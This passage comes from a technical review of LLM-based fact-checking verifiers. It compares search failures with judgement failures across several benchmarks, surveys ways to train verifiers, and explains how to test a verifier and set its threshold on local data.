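Usmanova and colleagues conclude that search is the main bottleneck. This is clearly right for Claude on AVeriTeC, where correct evidence removes about four-fifths of its errors. But for Llama 70B, a weak verifier, correct evidence removes fewer than half of the errors on every dataset. On SciFact, it gets about 53% of claims wrong with retrieved evidence and would still get about 35% wrong with correct evidence.

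On ClimateCheck, the oddest case, both Llama models scored higher with the claim alone than with retrieved evidence, by 24 points for the smaller model and 19 for the larger. A simple classifier that uses only the words of the claim reached 60%, while the two contest systems, which do search, reached 37% and 40%. Random guessing scored 35%. The classifier had trained on other ClimateCheck posts, so it had probably learned which kinds of wording tend to go with which verdict. This helps it score well on ClimateCheck but has little to do with checking facts. The posts also share very few words with the abstracts that bear on them, which makes keyword search unreliable.

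Claude's accuracy on AVeriTeC fell from 81% without evidence to 38% with retrieved evidence, but this may be partly because Claude followed its instructions correctly. The keyword search found only about 13% of the annotated evidence in its top five results. A verifier that follows its instructions should answer "not enough information" when the passages are irrelevant, but the benchmark counts this as an error because its labels are based on the right evidence. The 81% may also come largely from memory, because AVeriTeC takes its claims from fact-checking websites that could have been in Claude's training data. Correct evidence added only four right answers to the 51 that Claude gave without evidence.

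Letting Claude request a second search raised its score on AVeriTeC from 24 correct answers to 30, but lowered it on ClimateCheck from 33 to 31. The samples are too small for either change to be firm evidence about agents. Both results are well below Claude's scores when it was given the correct evidence, which were 55 on AVeriTeC and 39 on ClimateCheck.

Measuring search and verdicts separately also explains some of the changes in ranking. Sanctuary, the contest's runner-up, had the best macro F1 on SciFact, at 70.0, but its 31.4 on ClimateCheck was slightly worse than random guessing. On AVeriTeC, 71% of its verdicts were correct, compared with 61% for the winner, AIC CTU. But AIC CTU led by 0.54 to 0.22 on the contest's own score, which depends on how well the retrieved evidence matches the annotators'. On ClimateCheck, AIC CTU's evidence score fell to zero, probably because its search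 method does not scale to so many abstracts.

Usmanova and colleagues also had two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort 40 errors into model mistakes, annotation mistakes and debatable cases. Each model classed 38% of the errors as annotation mistakes or debatable cases. In one debatable case, the claim said that a protein "regulates" inflammation and the abstract said "modulates". The two models agreed on 72% of the errors (kappa 0.55). They are closely related, so people might have agreed with them less. The team therefore treats differences of less than about five points between systems as possible label noise.

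This sorting does not separate failures of search from failures of judgement. The Arctic claim counts as a model mistake, and so does a post about melting ice caps for which the system retrieved an unrelated paper on sea temperatures. To separate the two kinds of failure, a developer would need to divide the model mistakes again by whether the verifier had the evidence it needed.

### Verifiers that find the passage and still say no

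Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, separated failures of search from failures of judgement by hand. Their system checks what peer reviewers write about a scientific paper against the paper itself. For the error analysis, they used 500 simpler claims that a model had extracted from the papers, so every claim should be supported. They read 150 errors, 30 from each of five verifiers.

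| Type of error | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 55.3% (83) | The verifier had the right passage but rejected the claim, or accepted it only in part, over a detail such as an exact count or a reference to an appendix |
| Missed passage | 36.0% (54) | The supporting passage was not among the ten that the search returned |
| Unreadable output | 8.7% (13) | The program could not extract a verdict |

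The team describes more than 90% of the errors as strictness or search failures rather than faulty reasoning. But being too strict about good evidence is a failure of judgement, even if clearer instructions might fix it. Every claim in the sample is also supported, so the sample cannot include wrong acceptances, and a verifier that approved everything would score 100%.

The same claims allow the first and third tests, because the team knew which passage each claim came from.

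| Verifier | Ten retrieved passages | Correct passage only | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90.4% | 98.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.2% | 95.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.4% | 86.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.4% | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0% | 81.6% | 75.3% |

Supplying the correct passage removes almost nine-tenths of o4-mini's errors but only a tenth of Claude Haiku's, so the average shares in the hand-sorted sample describe neither model well. The result for o4-mini also casts some doubt on the sorting. If 55% of its errors came from strictness alone, it should still reject about 5% of the claims when it has the correct passage, but it rejects only 1.2%. Either o4-mini is less strict than the others, or some verdicts that looked too strict were reasonable because the missing detail was in a passage the search had not found.

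The best search method returned the source passage for only 53% of the claims, yet o4-mini correctly accepted 90% of the claims with that method. It must have accepted more than a third of the claims without seeing the passage they came from. Other parts of the paper may have supported these claims, or o4-mini may have accepted them because they sounded plausible. Adding false versions of the same claims to the test would show which explanation is right.

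*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* found similar caution in small models. For each claim, all the models received the same five sentences from the source.

| Error | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "not enough evidence" on a supported claim (858 claims) | 289 | 206 | not published |
| Accepted a claim that lacked enough evidence (1,025 claims) | 35 | 65 | 179 |
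| Accepted a contradicted claim (152 claims) | 2 | 32 | 57 |

Qwen3 did not accept a third of the supported claims, while Mistral missed at most 18% of them but wrongly accepted far more of the unsupported claims. The models were given the same retrieved sentences, so the differences between them come from judgement. Search failures probably explain few of the errors on claims from SciFact, since the five retrieved sentences included at least one annotated evidence sentence for 94% of the claims in a tuning set. However, about two-thirds of the supported claims come from another dataset, CliniFact, and the paper does not measure how well the search worked on it.

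The balance between search and judgement errors can be quite different when a system searches a large collection. Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, read 250 errors by a system that searches Wikipedia and found that failed searches were the main problem, especially those that returned passages about the wrong person or thing. This kind of mistake is less likely when a system searches a single paper. The share of errors due to search therefore depends on what the verifier searches, so a developer cannot assume that Peerify's 36% applies to another system.

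### When the whole source does not help

The Peerify benchmark also has 800 claims from real peer reviews, with four possible verdicts. On the 300 that people labelled, the verifiers scored only slightly higher with the whole paper than with search. GPT-5-mini scored 31.7% with the whole paper and 29.7% with its best search method, and o4-mini scored 26.7% and 25.7%. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning, not search, limits the verifiers on these claims.

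The results on the simpler claims weaken this argument. On those claims, all five verifiers did worse with the whole paper than with ten passages, although four did better when given the correct passage. Providing the whole paper removes the search problem but makes the relevant lines harder to find, so the two effects can cancel out. An unchanged score in the whole-source test therefore can't rule out a search problem.

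The labels are a bigger concern. One set of labels for the 800 review claims is based on the authors' replies to the reviewers, and it counts a claim as supported if the authors agree with it. Authors may concede a point they disagree with to avoid conflict, or dispute one that is correct. A second set is based on the papers themselves. The two sets agree on 175 of the 800 claims (21.9%), and chance alone would produce about 20% agreement given how often each verdict occurs. The hand-labelled claims have almost the same mix of verdicts as the reply-based labels, so the hand labels probably depend on the replies too.

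The labels for these claims rest on the authors' replies, which a verifier that reads only the paper can hardly be expected to predict. The low scores may therefore reflect missing evidence rather than bad search or bad judgement. The labels based on the papers are a fairer test, and o4-mini scored 44.2% on them with the whole paper and 51.4% with its best search method.

### How the method of search shapes the mistakes

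Huang and colleagues compared search-based verifiers on DeepFact-Bench, where experts had revised the labels in several rounds. All the verifiers in the table used the same language model, GPT-4.1, so the differences come from how each one searches and what it does with the results. Precision is measured for the verdict "supported". The published scores imply that about 61% of the claims are supported, and the TNR column is calculated from that figure.

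| Verifier | Accuracy | Precision | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | about 77% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | about 80% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | about 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | about 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | about 76% |

SAFE splits an answer into small facts, sends a series of queries to Google for each one and judges it from the snippets in the search results. VeriScore works similarly. This suits simple facts that a snippet may state outright, such as a date of birth. But the evidence for a claim in DeepFact-Bench is often spread across a scientific paper. If no snippet confirms the claim, these systems usually label it unsupported. They therefore reject more than half of the supported claims, though the claims they accept are more likely to be right. Splitting can make this worse. If a sentence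 contains three facts and the system independently confirms each one 74% of the time, all three pass only about 41% of the time.

FIRE can search again until it is confident, which raises its TPR but lowers its TNR. The imbalance is much larger for GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that plans searches, reads widely and combines what it finds into an answer. It accepted almost every supported claim but also nearly four-fifths of the unsupported ones. According to Huang and colleagues, such agents tend to accept evidence on the right topic even if it does not establish the particular claim. A larger search budget raised GPT-Researcher's cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim and slightly lowered its accuracy, to 68.3%, so its errors probably did not come from searching too little.

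GPT-Researcher's accuracy is 13 points higher than SAFE's, but their balanced accuracy is almost the same, at about 60%. SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE all have lower accuracy than a program that approves every claim, which would score about 61%. Even SAFE's precision of 76% is only 15 points higher than that of accepting claims at random.

DeepFact-Eval, the team's own verifier, first searches broadly and summarises the documents it finds. It then searches each document for specific details that the summary may have left out. This second step addresses the weakness of snippets and of loose topical matches, though at $1.16 per claim it is expensive. The comparison with other verifiers may be biased by DeepFact-Eval's own label challenges. It also changes search and judgement together, so it cannot show how much each contributes. To separate the two, the team would have to give the other verifiers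 the evidence that DeepFact-Eval found.

### Reading the trace step by step

Long medical answers rarely come with marked evidence, so researchers cannot replace the retrieved passages with correct ones. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026; a different team from DeepFact's) graded the passages and the verifiers' rationales instead. They developed two sets of error types over six rounds and had Claude Opus 4.7 apply them. The table shows the results for the best search method, Qwen3-Embedding, and for GPT-5.4 as the verifier.

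| Stage | Requirement | Typical failure | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Concerns the same thing as the claim | It covers a related drug or condition | 56.5% |
| Passage | Has the same scope | It describes adults in general, and the claim is about pregnancy | 27% |
| Passage | Comes from a reliable source | It is an opinion piece or a weak study | 53.5% |
| Passage | Confirms or contradicts the claim | It only mentions the topic | 42% |
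| Passage | Is complete | The text is cut off | 95.5% |
| Reasoning | Uses the relevant passages | It ignores a conflicting passage | 96.4% |
| Reasoning | Reads them correctly | It misreads a clinical term | 98.6% |
| Reasoning | Draws a sound conclusion | It treats evidence as a contradiction when it is not | 91.8% |
| Reasoning | Is as confident as the evidence allows | It is too certain | 94.7% |
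| Reasoning | Leads to the verdict given | The verdict contradicts the rationale | 99.6% |
| Reasoning | Uses only the evidence | It invents a fact | 100% |

Only 14.5% of the passages met all five requirements, while 89% of GPT-5.4's rationales met all six of theirs. This strongly suggests that search is the weaker stage, although the two percentages are not directly comparable because each claim came with ten passages and one good passage may be enough.

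GPT-5.4 nevertheless missed most of the errors that clinicians had confirmed. Clinicians had originally marked 225 sentences in the test set as wrong, and a second review upheld 86 of those judgements. GPT-5.4 found a contradicted claim in 22 of the 86 sentences, or 25.6%. If verdicts of "no evidence" and "ambiguous" also count as unsupported, as they would for most verifiers in this report, it caught 48, or 55.8%, but it also flagged about 54 of the 139 sentences that the second review had cleared.

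Changing one stage at a time did not solve the problem. The four search methods found between 18.6% and 25.6% of the errors, with no significant difference between them. Searching Google instead of the collection of 30.3 million medical passages lowered the share found to 17.4%. With longer reasoning, GPT-5.4 used eight times as many tokens and again found 25.6%. Huang, Dai and colleagues suggest that connecting some claims to the evidence requires clinical knowledge, for example to convert a dose per kilogram into an adult dose.

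One claim shows how search and judgement interact. A chatbot had written that dizziness upon standing is also known as orthostatic hypotension. Strictly, the term means a drop in blood pressure, and dizziness is only one possible symptom. GPT-5.4 explained this and rejected the claim when it had passages from medical reference works. When it had Google results instead, it accepted the claim, partly because a university hospital's page used the two terms interchangeably. The search had also found pages with the correct definition, but GPT-5.4 gave too much weight to the misleading one.

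Traces can also show when a verifier reaches the right answer for bad reasons. Mistral Small 3 found 30 of the 86 errors, more than GPT-5.4, but only 64% of Mistral's rationales were sound. The team attributes most of this to lucky guesses, and the difference between the two models is within the margin of error. Someone who chose a verifier only by the number of errors it found might pick the one that reasons worse.

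Grading rationales is only moderately reliable. Claude and the human annotators agreed on 80% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.57. Agreement was lowest, at 0.26, on whether the verifier had used the relevant passages, because a rationale often doesn't show which passages influenced it. A more direct check is to remove a passage and run the verifier again. If the verdict stays the same, the verifier probably did not depend on that passage, even if its rationale cites it.

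## Making a verifier more accurate

A verifier that overlooks details needs a different fix from one that rejects accurate paraphrases, and fixing the first problem can make the second worse. Developers should therefore compare the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) before and after any change. The main ways to improve a verifier are to add worked examples to its prompt, train it on deliberately created errors, train it to reason before it answers, or split claims into smaller ones.

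### Worked examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting requires no training. Seo and colleagues used nine examples, three for each verdict (supported, not supported and contradicted). They drew them at random from their own synthetic multi-hop data and from ANLI, a public dataset of claims that people wrote to mislead language models. Large models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B drafted the rationales, which the team checked and edited. All 12 general language models received the same examples.

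To measure how much the choice of examples matters, the team made four more sets the same way and tested them on four models. The table shows macro F1 on ClearFacts, the corrected benchmark.

| Model | Zero-shot | Original nine examples | Range over four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.4 to 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 85.3 to 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 83.5 to 84.7 |
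| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.4 to 75.1 |

Every set scored at least 2.3 points higher than the zero-shot prompt, and no model's score varied by more than 1.7 points between sets. However, the prompt is longer because every call has to include nine documents and their rationales.

The paper says in one place that all but one of the 12 language models improved, and in another that "12 out of 13 models" did. The scores by dataset support the first count. The exception is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score fell from 86.0 to about 84.4. The thirteenth verifier, MiniCheck, has no few-shot score.

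The examples may have taught the models to reason better, or only to apply the benchmark's standard. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because the few-shot prompt also has different instructions, which nobody tested without the examples. These instructions are stricter about missing information than the zero-shot ones, and they require the model to mark each step as extraction, inference or conclusion.

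Most of the evidence suggests that the few-shot examples help by showing models what standard to apply when judging a claim. Averaged over the 12 models, the few-shot prompt added 5.2 points on the LLM-AggreFact claims and 4.2 on Hover, but only 0.1 on CoverBench, where reasoning should matter most. o1 and o3-mini each lost more than three points on CoverBench. Seo and colleagues suggest that its tables and other formats are too varied for nine examples to cover.

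The models also became stricter, as their verdicts on the ambiguous claims in GrayFacts showed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model to lose accuracy, had already been the strictest of the 12. On the LLM-AggreFact claims, the average gain was 6.5 points when measured against the uncorrected labels and 5.2 against the corrected ones. The new prompt therefore brought the models closer to the original annotators, including on some labels that reviewers later overturned.

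The gain on Hover is the best sign of improved reasoning, since some of the examples were multi-hop, but greater strictness could also have produced it. Anyone who wants a more lenient verifier would do better to write examples that show how much support a claim needs, because these nine would probably make it stricter.

### Training on manufactured errors

Small verifiers often miss one part of a claim or fail to connect two sentences. The training data described in *MiniCheck* target both weaknesses. One of its two methods starts from a claim and builds a document around it:

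1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact that a bridge opened in 1932, they might be "The tunnel opened in 1930" and "The bridge opened two years after the tunnel."
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out. If the remaining information no longer supports the fact, this document goes into the data as one that does not support the claim.
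5. The facts are recombined into smaller claims, of which a claim with three facts gives seven. A document that lacks half the support for one fact still supports every combination without that fact.

The last step gives the verifier pairs of examples that share a document and differ in a single fact, so it can't get both right from the topic alone. The other method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence. The program then deletes the source sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judges which facts are still supported. It also checks each summary against the other two thirds.

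Together the methods produced 14,000 synthetic examples, which the team added to 21,000 from ANLI. (Seo and colleagues give the reverse proportions for the later seven-billion-parameter version.) A Flan-T5 model had a balanced accuracy of 61.4% on LLM-AggreFact when trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples, and 74.7% when trained on the mixture. AlignScore, which had already been trained on 4.7 million examples, provides a cleaner test of the synthetic data. Further training on the 14,000 synthetic examples alone raised its score from 70.4% to 72.7%.

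MiniCheck's examples combine sentences within one document, while a multi-hop claim may need several documents. Seo and colleagues addressed this gap with ClearCheck, an eight-billion-parameter verifier. Llama 3.1 405B built its training claims from Wikipedia:

1. Extract a fact from one article. The article on computers gives "Computers can execute programs."
2. Ask a question about that fact: "What is a computer program?"
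3. Find another article that answers it. The article on computer programs describes a set of instructions in a programming language.
4. Repeat to lengthen the chain, then write a claim that draws on the collected facts, such as "Computers can execute instructions written in a programming language."
5. Make unsupported versions. Removing the second article leaves the claim without part of its evidence, and changing "programming language" to "spoken language" contradicts it.

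(The paper's example ends at the third step, and the claims in the last two steps extend it.) Removing an article does not always remove the support for a claim. For example, the article on computers might also explain what a program is. MiniCheck's method uses GPT-4 to check whether support remains, but Seo and colleagues describe no such check, so some of ClearCheck's training labels may be wrong.

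They added 25,200 of these examples to 57,000 from ANLI. For every example, the larger model wrote both a direct answer and a rationale followed by an answer, and Llama 3.1 8B learned to produce either. The training loss was the average of the two:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{direct}} + L_{\text{rationale}}\right)$$

Training took about five hours on eight A100 processors, or 40 processor-hours.

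| Training data | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | CoverBench | Hover | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI alone | 80.8 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| ANLI and multi-hop examples (ClearCheck) | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 | 83.8 |

The gains are concentrated in the areas the team set out to improve. The 12.8% gain the paper reports on CoverBench is relative to the starting score and equals 7.5 points. ClearCheck closes about half the gap between MiniCheck and few-shot o1 on CoverBench, and nearly two-thirds of it on Hover, according to the more reliable scores in the appendix.

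Further tests changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training | Answers directly | Writes a rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI alone, learning both kinds of answer | 81.1 | 81.7 |
| ANLI and multi-hop, learning direct answers only | 80.9 | not applicable |
| ANLI and multi-hop, learning both (ClearCheck) | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| The same, starting from MiniCheck's base model | 82.8 | 81.9 |

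The multi-hop examples helped only when the model learned to write rationales as well as direct answers. Writing a rationale at the time of use did not improve accuracy further. A developer could therefore train with rationales, run the verifier in its direct mode, which uses less compute, and request a rationale only when a person needs to review a verdict. When ClearCheck starts from MiniCheck's base model, it leads MiniCheck by 1.6 points, or about 25 claims, which could be chance.

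Verifiers may need training examples from the specialised field they will check. *FISCAL* (2025) trained the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck on synthetic financial claims and raised its accuracy from 69.2% to 75.6% on the FinDVer dataset and from 58.6% to 62.6% on Fin-Fact. Without such training, a specialised verifier can do badly on unfamiliar material. *PremiseCheck* (2026) looks for factual errors in peer reviews by checking the premises behind each comment. Its ROC AUC was 63.0% with the decision model Jev as its verifier and 54.0% with MiniCheck, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Large models as well as small ones can also struggle with structured data. On *ClaimDB* (2026), which tests claims against large databases and has three possible verdicts, 17 of 30 models scored below 55%.

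### Splitting claims or checking them whole

Splitting a claim into parts makes the verifier check each one, so it is a natural remedy for missed details. But it also creates more chances to reject a supported claim, because if any part fails, the whole claim fails.

MiniCheck found no consistent benefit from splitting claims. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 75.3% to 75.6% but lowered the best MiniCheck model's from 74.7% to 73.3%. It also raised the cost of checking the test set with GPT-4 from $107 to $212. Rewriting claims to replace pronouns and other unclear references did not help either, although it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. MiniCheck still predicts that rewriting will matter when a system has to search for evidence.

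In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) repeated the comparison on ClearFacts with newer open-weight models. RefChecker splits a claim into subject-relation-object triples. VeriScore splits it into sentences that keep their qualifiers, and TriQua attaches the qualifiers to triples as separate labels. The table gives macro F1, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Whole claim, few-shot | TriQua | VeriScore | RefChecker |
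|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 86.2 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 87.6 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 86.2 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| GLM-5 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 76.3 |

Checking the whole claim gave the best overall score with every model. Splitting a claim can lose context, as in the paper's example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." RefChecker's output includes the triple that France has a population of 64.5 million, without the exclusion. Evidence that counts the overseas departments would contradict this triple even if the sentence is right. Splitting can also hide an error. If the claim is that a flood caused a factory to close, there may be evidence for the flood and for the closure but none for the causal link.

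With Qwen3.5 122B, TriQua reduced TPR from 80.8% to 73.4% and barely changed TNR, which rose from 96.4% to 96.5%. The model already caught nearly all the unsupported claims when it checked them whole, so splitting them could catch few more. A more lenient verifier can gain more from splitting, as GauntletScore did by checking long news summaries one sentence at a time.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The prompt for whole claims contains worked examples and TriQua's verification prompt does not, so splitting may not account for the entire gap. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Liu and colleagues read 50 claims from the runs with Qwen3.5 122B that TriQua rejected but that were labelled supported by both the benchmark and the whole-claim check. They attributed 23 of these disagreements to flaws in the original claims, such as overstatements or unsupported qualifiers, 20 to TriQua being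 too strict, and only four to faulty splitting.

The gap in TPR implies at least 67 disagreements of this kind. If 46% of them are label errors, about 31 labels are wrong. Correcting them would raise TriQua's score, lower that of the whole-claim check, and remove nearly all of the four-point gap. However, the team reviewed only claims that its own system had rejected. A fair test would also cover claims that TriQua accepted and the whole-claim check rejected.

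Splitting is still useful for scoring long answers and locating errors. Suppose a text places France in Europe and then gives the population sentence with the wrong year. VeriScore finds two claims and scores the text 50%. TriQua counts the year and the exclusion separately, so it finds four units and scores the text 75%. With Qwen3.5 397B as the model, TriQua's scores on 157 short biographies differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, and VeriScore's by 9.0. The comparison on ClearFacts also can't show whether smaller claims make better search queries, because ClearFacts supplies the evidence.

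### Training a verifier to reason

Reasoning can make a strong general model a much better verifier. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored an average of 84.4 with its reasoning mode on and 76.8 with it off, across the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets and Hover. The results for small verifiers are harder to interpret.

*ThinknCheck* reports 78.1% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact for a one-billion-parameter verifier that writes a rationale before giving a verdict, compared with 77.4% for the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck. But the smaller model was trained on rationales for claims from the benchmark's development set. This gave it an advantage over MiniCheck, because its training data had the same kinds of claims and labelling standards as the test data.

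A version trained on the same claims without rationales reached only 57.5%, but this 20-point gap probably greatly overstates the benefit of reasoning. A MiniCheck model about a third of the comparison model's size scored 72.6% on the original ten datasets without writing out any reasoning, so the comparison model's training may have gone wrong. The comparison model's balanced accuracy on SciFact was 21.7%, much worse than guessing. The same table gives MiniCheck 50.0% on SciFact, although Seo and colleagues measured a macro F1 of almost 90 on their SciFact claims.

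Adding a small, targeted set of about 1,000 scientific and arithmetic examples had a more believable effect. It raised the verifier's accuracy on claims made from school maths problems from 52.2% to 61.0%, still not far above guessing, and added about one point on LLM-AggreFact.

*ThinknCheck* also tried reinforcement learning, in which the verifier writes several answers for each claim and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. With rewards for the correct format and the correct verdict, balanced accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.2%. Rewarding correct verdicts had pushed the verifier further towards accepting any claim that reused the document's wording, a shortcut that error analyses had also found in other verifiers.

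Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, used a more detailed reward. SEVA is a three-billion-parameter verifier that matches parts of the claim to parts of the source, reasons in steps, gives a verdict with a confidence level, and names the type of error. It writes eight answers to each claim, and training compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

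$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the result is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Yuan and colleagues found that training stalled when only the verdict earned a reward, and they attribute this to most answers scoring zero. That explanation is doubtful, because they estimate that 37% of answers succeeded at the start, so rewards still varied plenty overall. A likelier cause is that the eight answers to the same claim tended to succeed or fail together.

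The new reward gives 70% of its weight to format, evidence matching and reasoning steps, and 30% to the verdict and the error diagnosis. It also includes a small bonus or penalty that depends on confidence. SEVA's macro F1 on ClearFacts rose from 64.9 to 69.0. The share of answers in a readable format also rose, from 72% to 100%, which may explain part of the gain.

SEVA remains 12 points behind the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck and five behind Llama 3.1 8B, which was given nine examples and no extra training. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap with MiniCheck to training data, saying that MiniCheck had 57,000 examples and SEVA 5,000, although the MiniCheck paper reports 35,000 for its own model. Model size alone doesn't explain the gap, because a seven-billion-parameter version of SEVA, without reinforcement learning, scored 68.5.

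Under the scoring rules, an evidence match earns full marks if its fields contain text of a reasonable length and a valid status, and a reasoning step earns most of its marks in a similar way. The rules don't test whether the quoted passage appears in the source or supports the conclusion. SEVA's near-perfect score for evidence matching therefore shows that its output follows the required format, not that its reasoning is sound. SEVA also calls too many claims unsupported, a bias that Yuan and colleagues trace to the part of the reward given for error diagnoses.

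They then tried to match training to the verifier's weaknesses. In each round, the system identified the error types that the seven-billion-parameter version handled worst and created about three times as many new examples for those as for the types it handled best. After four rounds, macro F1 had fallen by 0.1 points on ClearFacts and by 12.4 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, but had risen by 14.9 on HaluEval, a set of hallucinations written by language models. They did not compare the targeted examples with randomly chosen ones, so the value of the targeting is unknown.

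One risk of this approach is that a verifier may be bad at identifying its own errors. *InFi-Check* (2026) tested whether models can identify the type of error in a claim. Llama 3.1 8B, without special training, recognised 77% of the error-free cases but only 31% of errors about names and entities and 4% of errors about what a pronoun refers to. It would be safer to choose new training data using error types assigned by people.

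FaithLens, an eight-billion-parameter verifier, had better results with reinforcement learning. It first learned from explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2. The team kept an explanation only if DeepSeek's verdict matched the label, the explanation made the correct verdict more likely, and the example helped with a varied set of other claims. Reinforcement learning then gave one point each for a correct verdict, a valid format, and an explanation that led an untrained Llama 3.1 8B to the correct verdict.

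Si and colleagues report that FaithLens outperforms GPT-5.2 and o3 over the 12 datasets, where o3 averages 82.1. These averages are not comparable with the public leaderboard. On ExpertQA, for example, o3 scores 79.6 in their tests, while the leading systems on the leaderboard reach only about 60%. The reward for explanations has a flaw, since an explanation that only states the right verdict could lead the weaker model to that verdict without giving a good reason for it.

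### Where ClearFacts scores now stand

| Verifier | Published | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1, few-shot | 2025 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, few-shot | 2026 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 2025 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, few-shot | 2026 | 86.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, few-shot | 2026 | 86.2 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 2025 | 83.8 |
| GLM-5, few-shot | 2026 | 83.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 2025 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, few-shot | 2025 | 73.9 |
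| SEVA 3B | 2026 | 69.0 |

The table does not show that verifiers have stopped improving, although its highest score dates from 2025. The large models added in 2026 are all open-weight, so the table does not include the best closed models of that year. o1's lead of 1.1 points over Qwen3.5 122B could also be due to chance.

The newer models also make mostly one kind of mistake, rejecting supported claims. Qwen3.5 122B rejects about 172 of the 897 supported claims and accepts about 25 of the 693 unsupported ones, so about seven in eight of its errors are rejections. All five open-weight models that Liu and colleagues tested reject at least 93.8% of the unsupported claims (TNR), and their macro F1 scores follow the order of the share of supported claims they accept (TPR). GLM-5, the largest of them, scores lowest because it accepts only 73% of the supported claims.

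These models rarely miss small errors on this benchmark, so further training to catch them would do little to improve their results on it. More lenient instructions or a different threshold would be easier to try first. Before making any of these changes, a developer should read a sample of the rejected claims. Some of the 172 rejections may be correct, because the audit behind ClearFacts was likely to miss claims wrongly labelled supported.

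## Using a verifier that makes mistakes

Many people have to use a verifier without modifying it. Its benchmark score is a poor guide to how often it will be wrong on their own material, because the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) change with the subject and with the language model that wrote the claims. The first step is therefore to test the verifier on a sample of that material.

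### A local test set

The sample should come from the systems the verifier will check, on the subjects they will write about. The evidence should take the same form as in daily use, whether whole documents, chunks or search results. The annotators and the verifier should follow the same written standard, and the annotators should not see the verifier's verdicts.

To measure a rate near $p$ to within a margin $e$, with 95% confidence, the team needs about

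$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

claims of the relevant kind. A TNR near 70% takes about 320 unsupported claims for a margin of 5 percentage points. A TPR near 90% takes about 140 supported ones.

Finding enough unsupported claims takes the most time. If 10% of claims are unsupported, people have to label about 3,200 to find 320. At four minutes per claim, the pace of the audit by Seo and colleagues, that would take one reader more than 210 hours. A margin of 10 points needs only about 80 unsupported claims, or 54 hours of reading, and is often enough to rule out a bad verifier.

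Looking for unsupported claims among those the verifier has flagged saves time but inflates the TNR. Suppose a random sample contains 20 unsupported claims and the verifier caught 14 of them, or 70%. Adding 60 more that the team found by reading flagged claims would raise the figure to 74 out of 80, or 92.5%, because the verifier had caught all 60. The team can sample flagged and passed claims separately if it weights each group by its real size, but it still has to read many passed claims to find the misses. Planting errors in supported claims takes less work, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a language model makes, so the results on them should be reported separately.

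### Choosing a threshold

Godbole and Jia tested alternatives to the usual threshold of 0.5 for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the four parts of RAGTruth, each with text from six language models. They set the threshold using human labels for one model's text, used it to estimate the share of unsupported sentences in the other five models' text, and repeated this for each model. One alternative, the "zero-bias" threshold, makes the share of sentences flagged as unsupported match the share labelled unsupported as closely as possible. The other maximises balanced accuracy. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points, and its last column shows the results of a correction formula discussed below.

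| Part of RAGTruth | No adjustment | Zero-bias threshold | Balanced-accuracy threshold | Correction formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |

The zero-bias threshold reduced the average error in 23 of the 24 trials. Tuning for balanced accuracy made the average worse in every part of the dataset.

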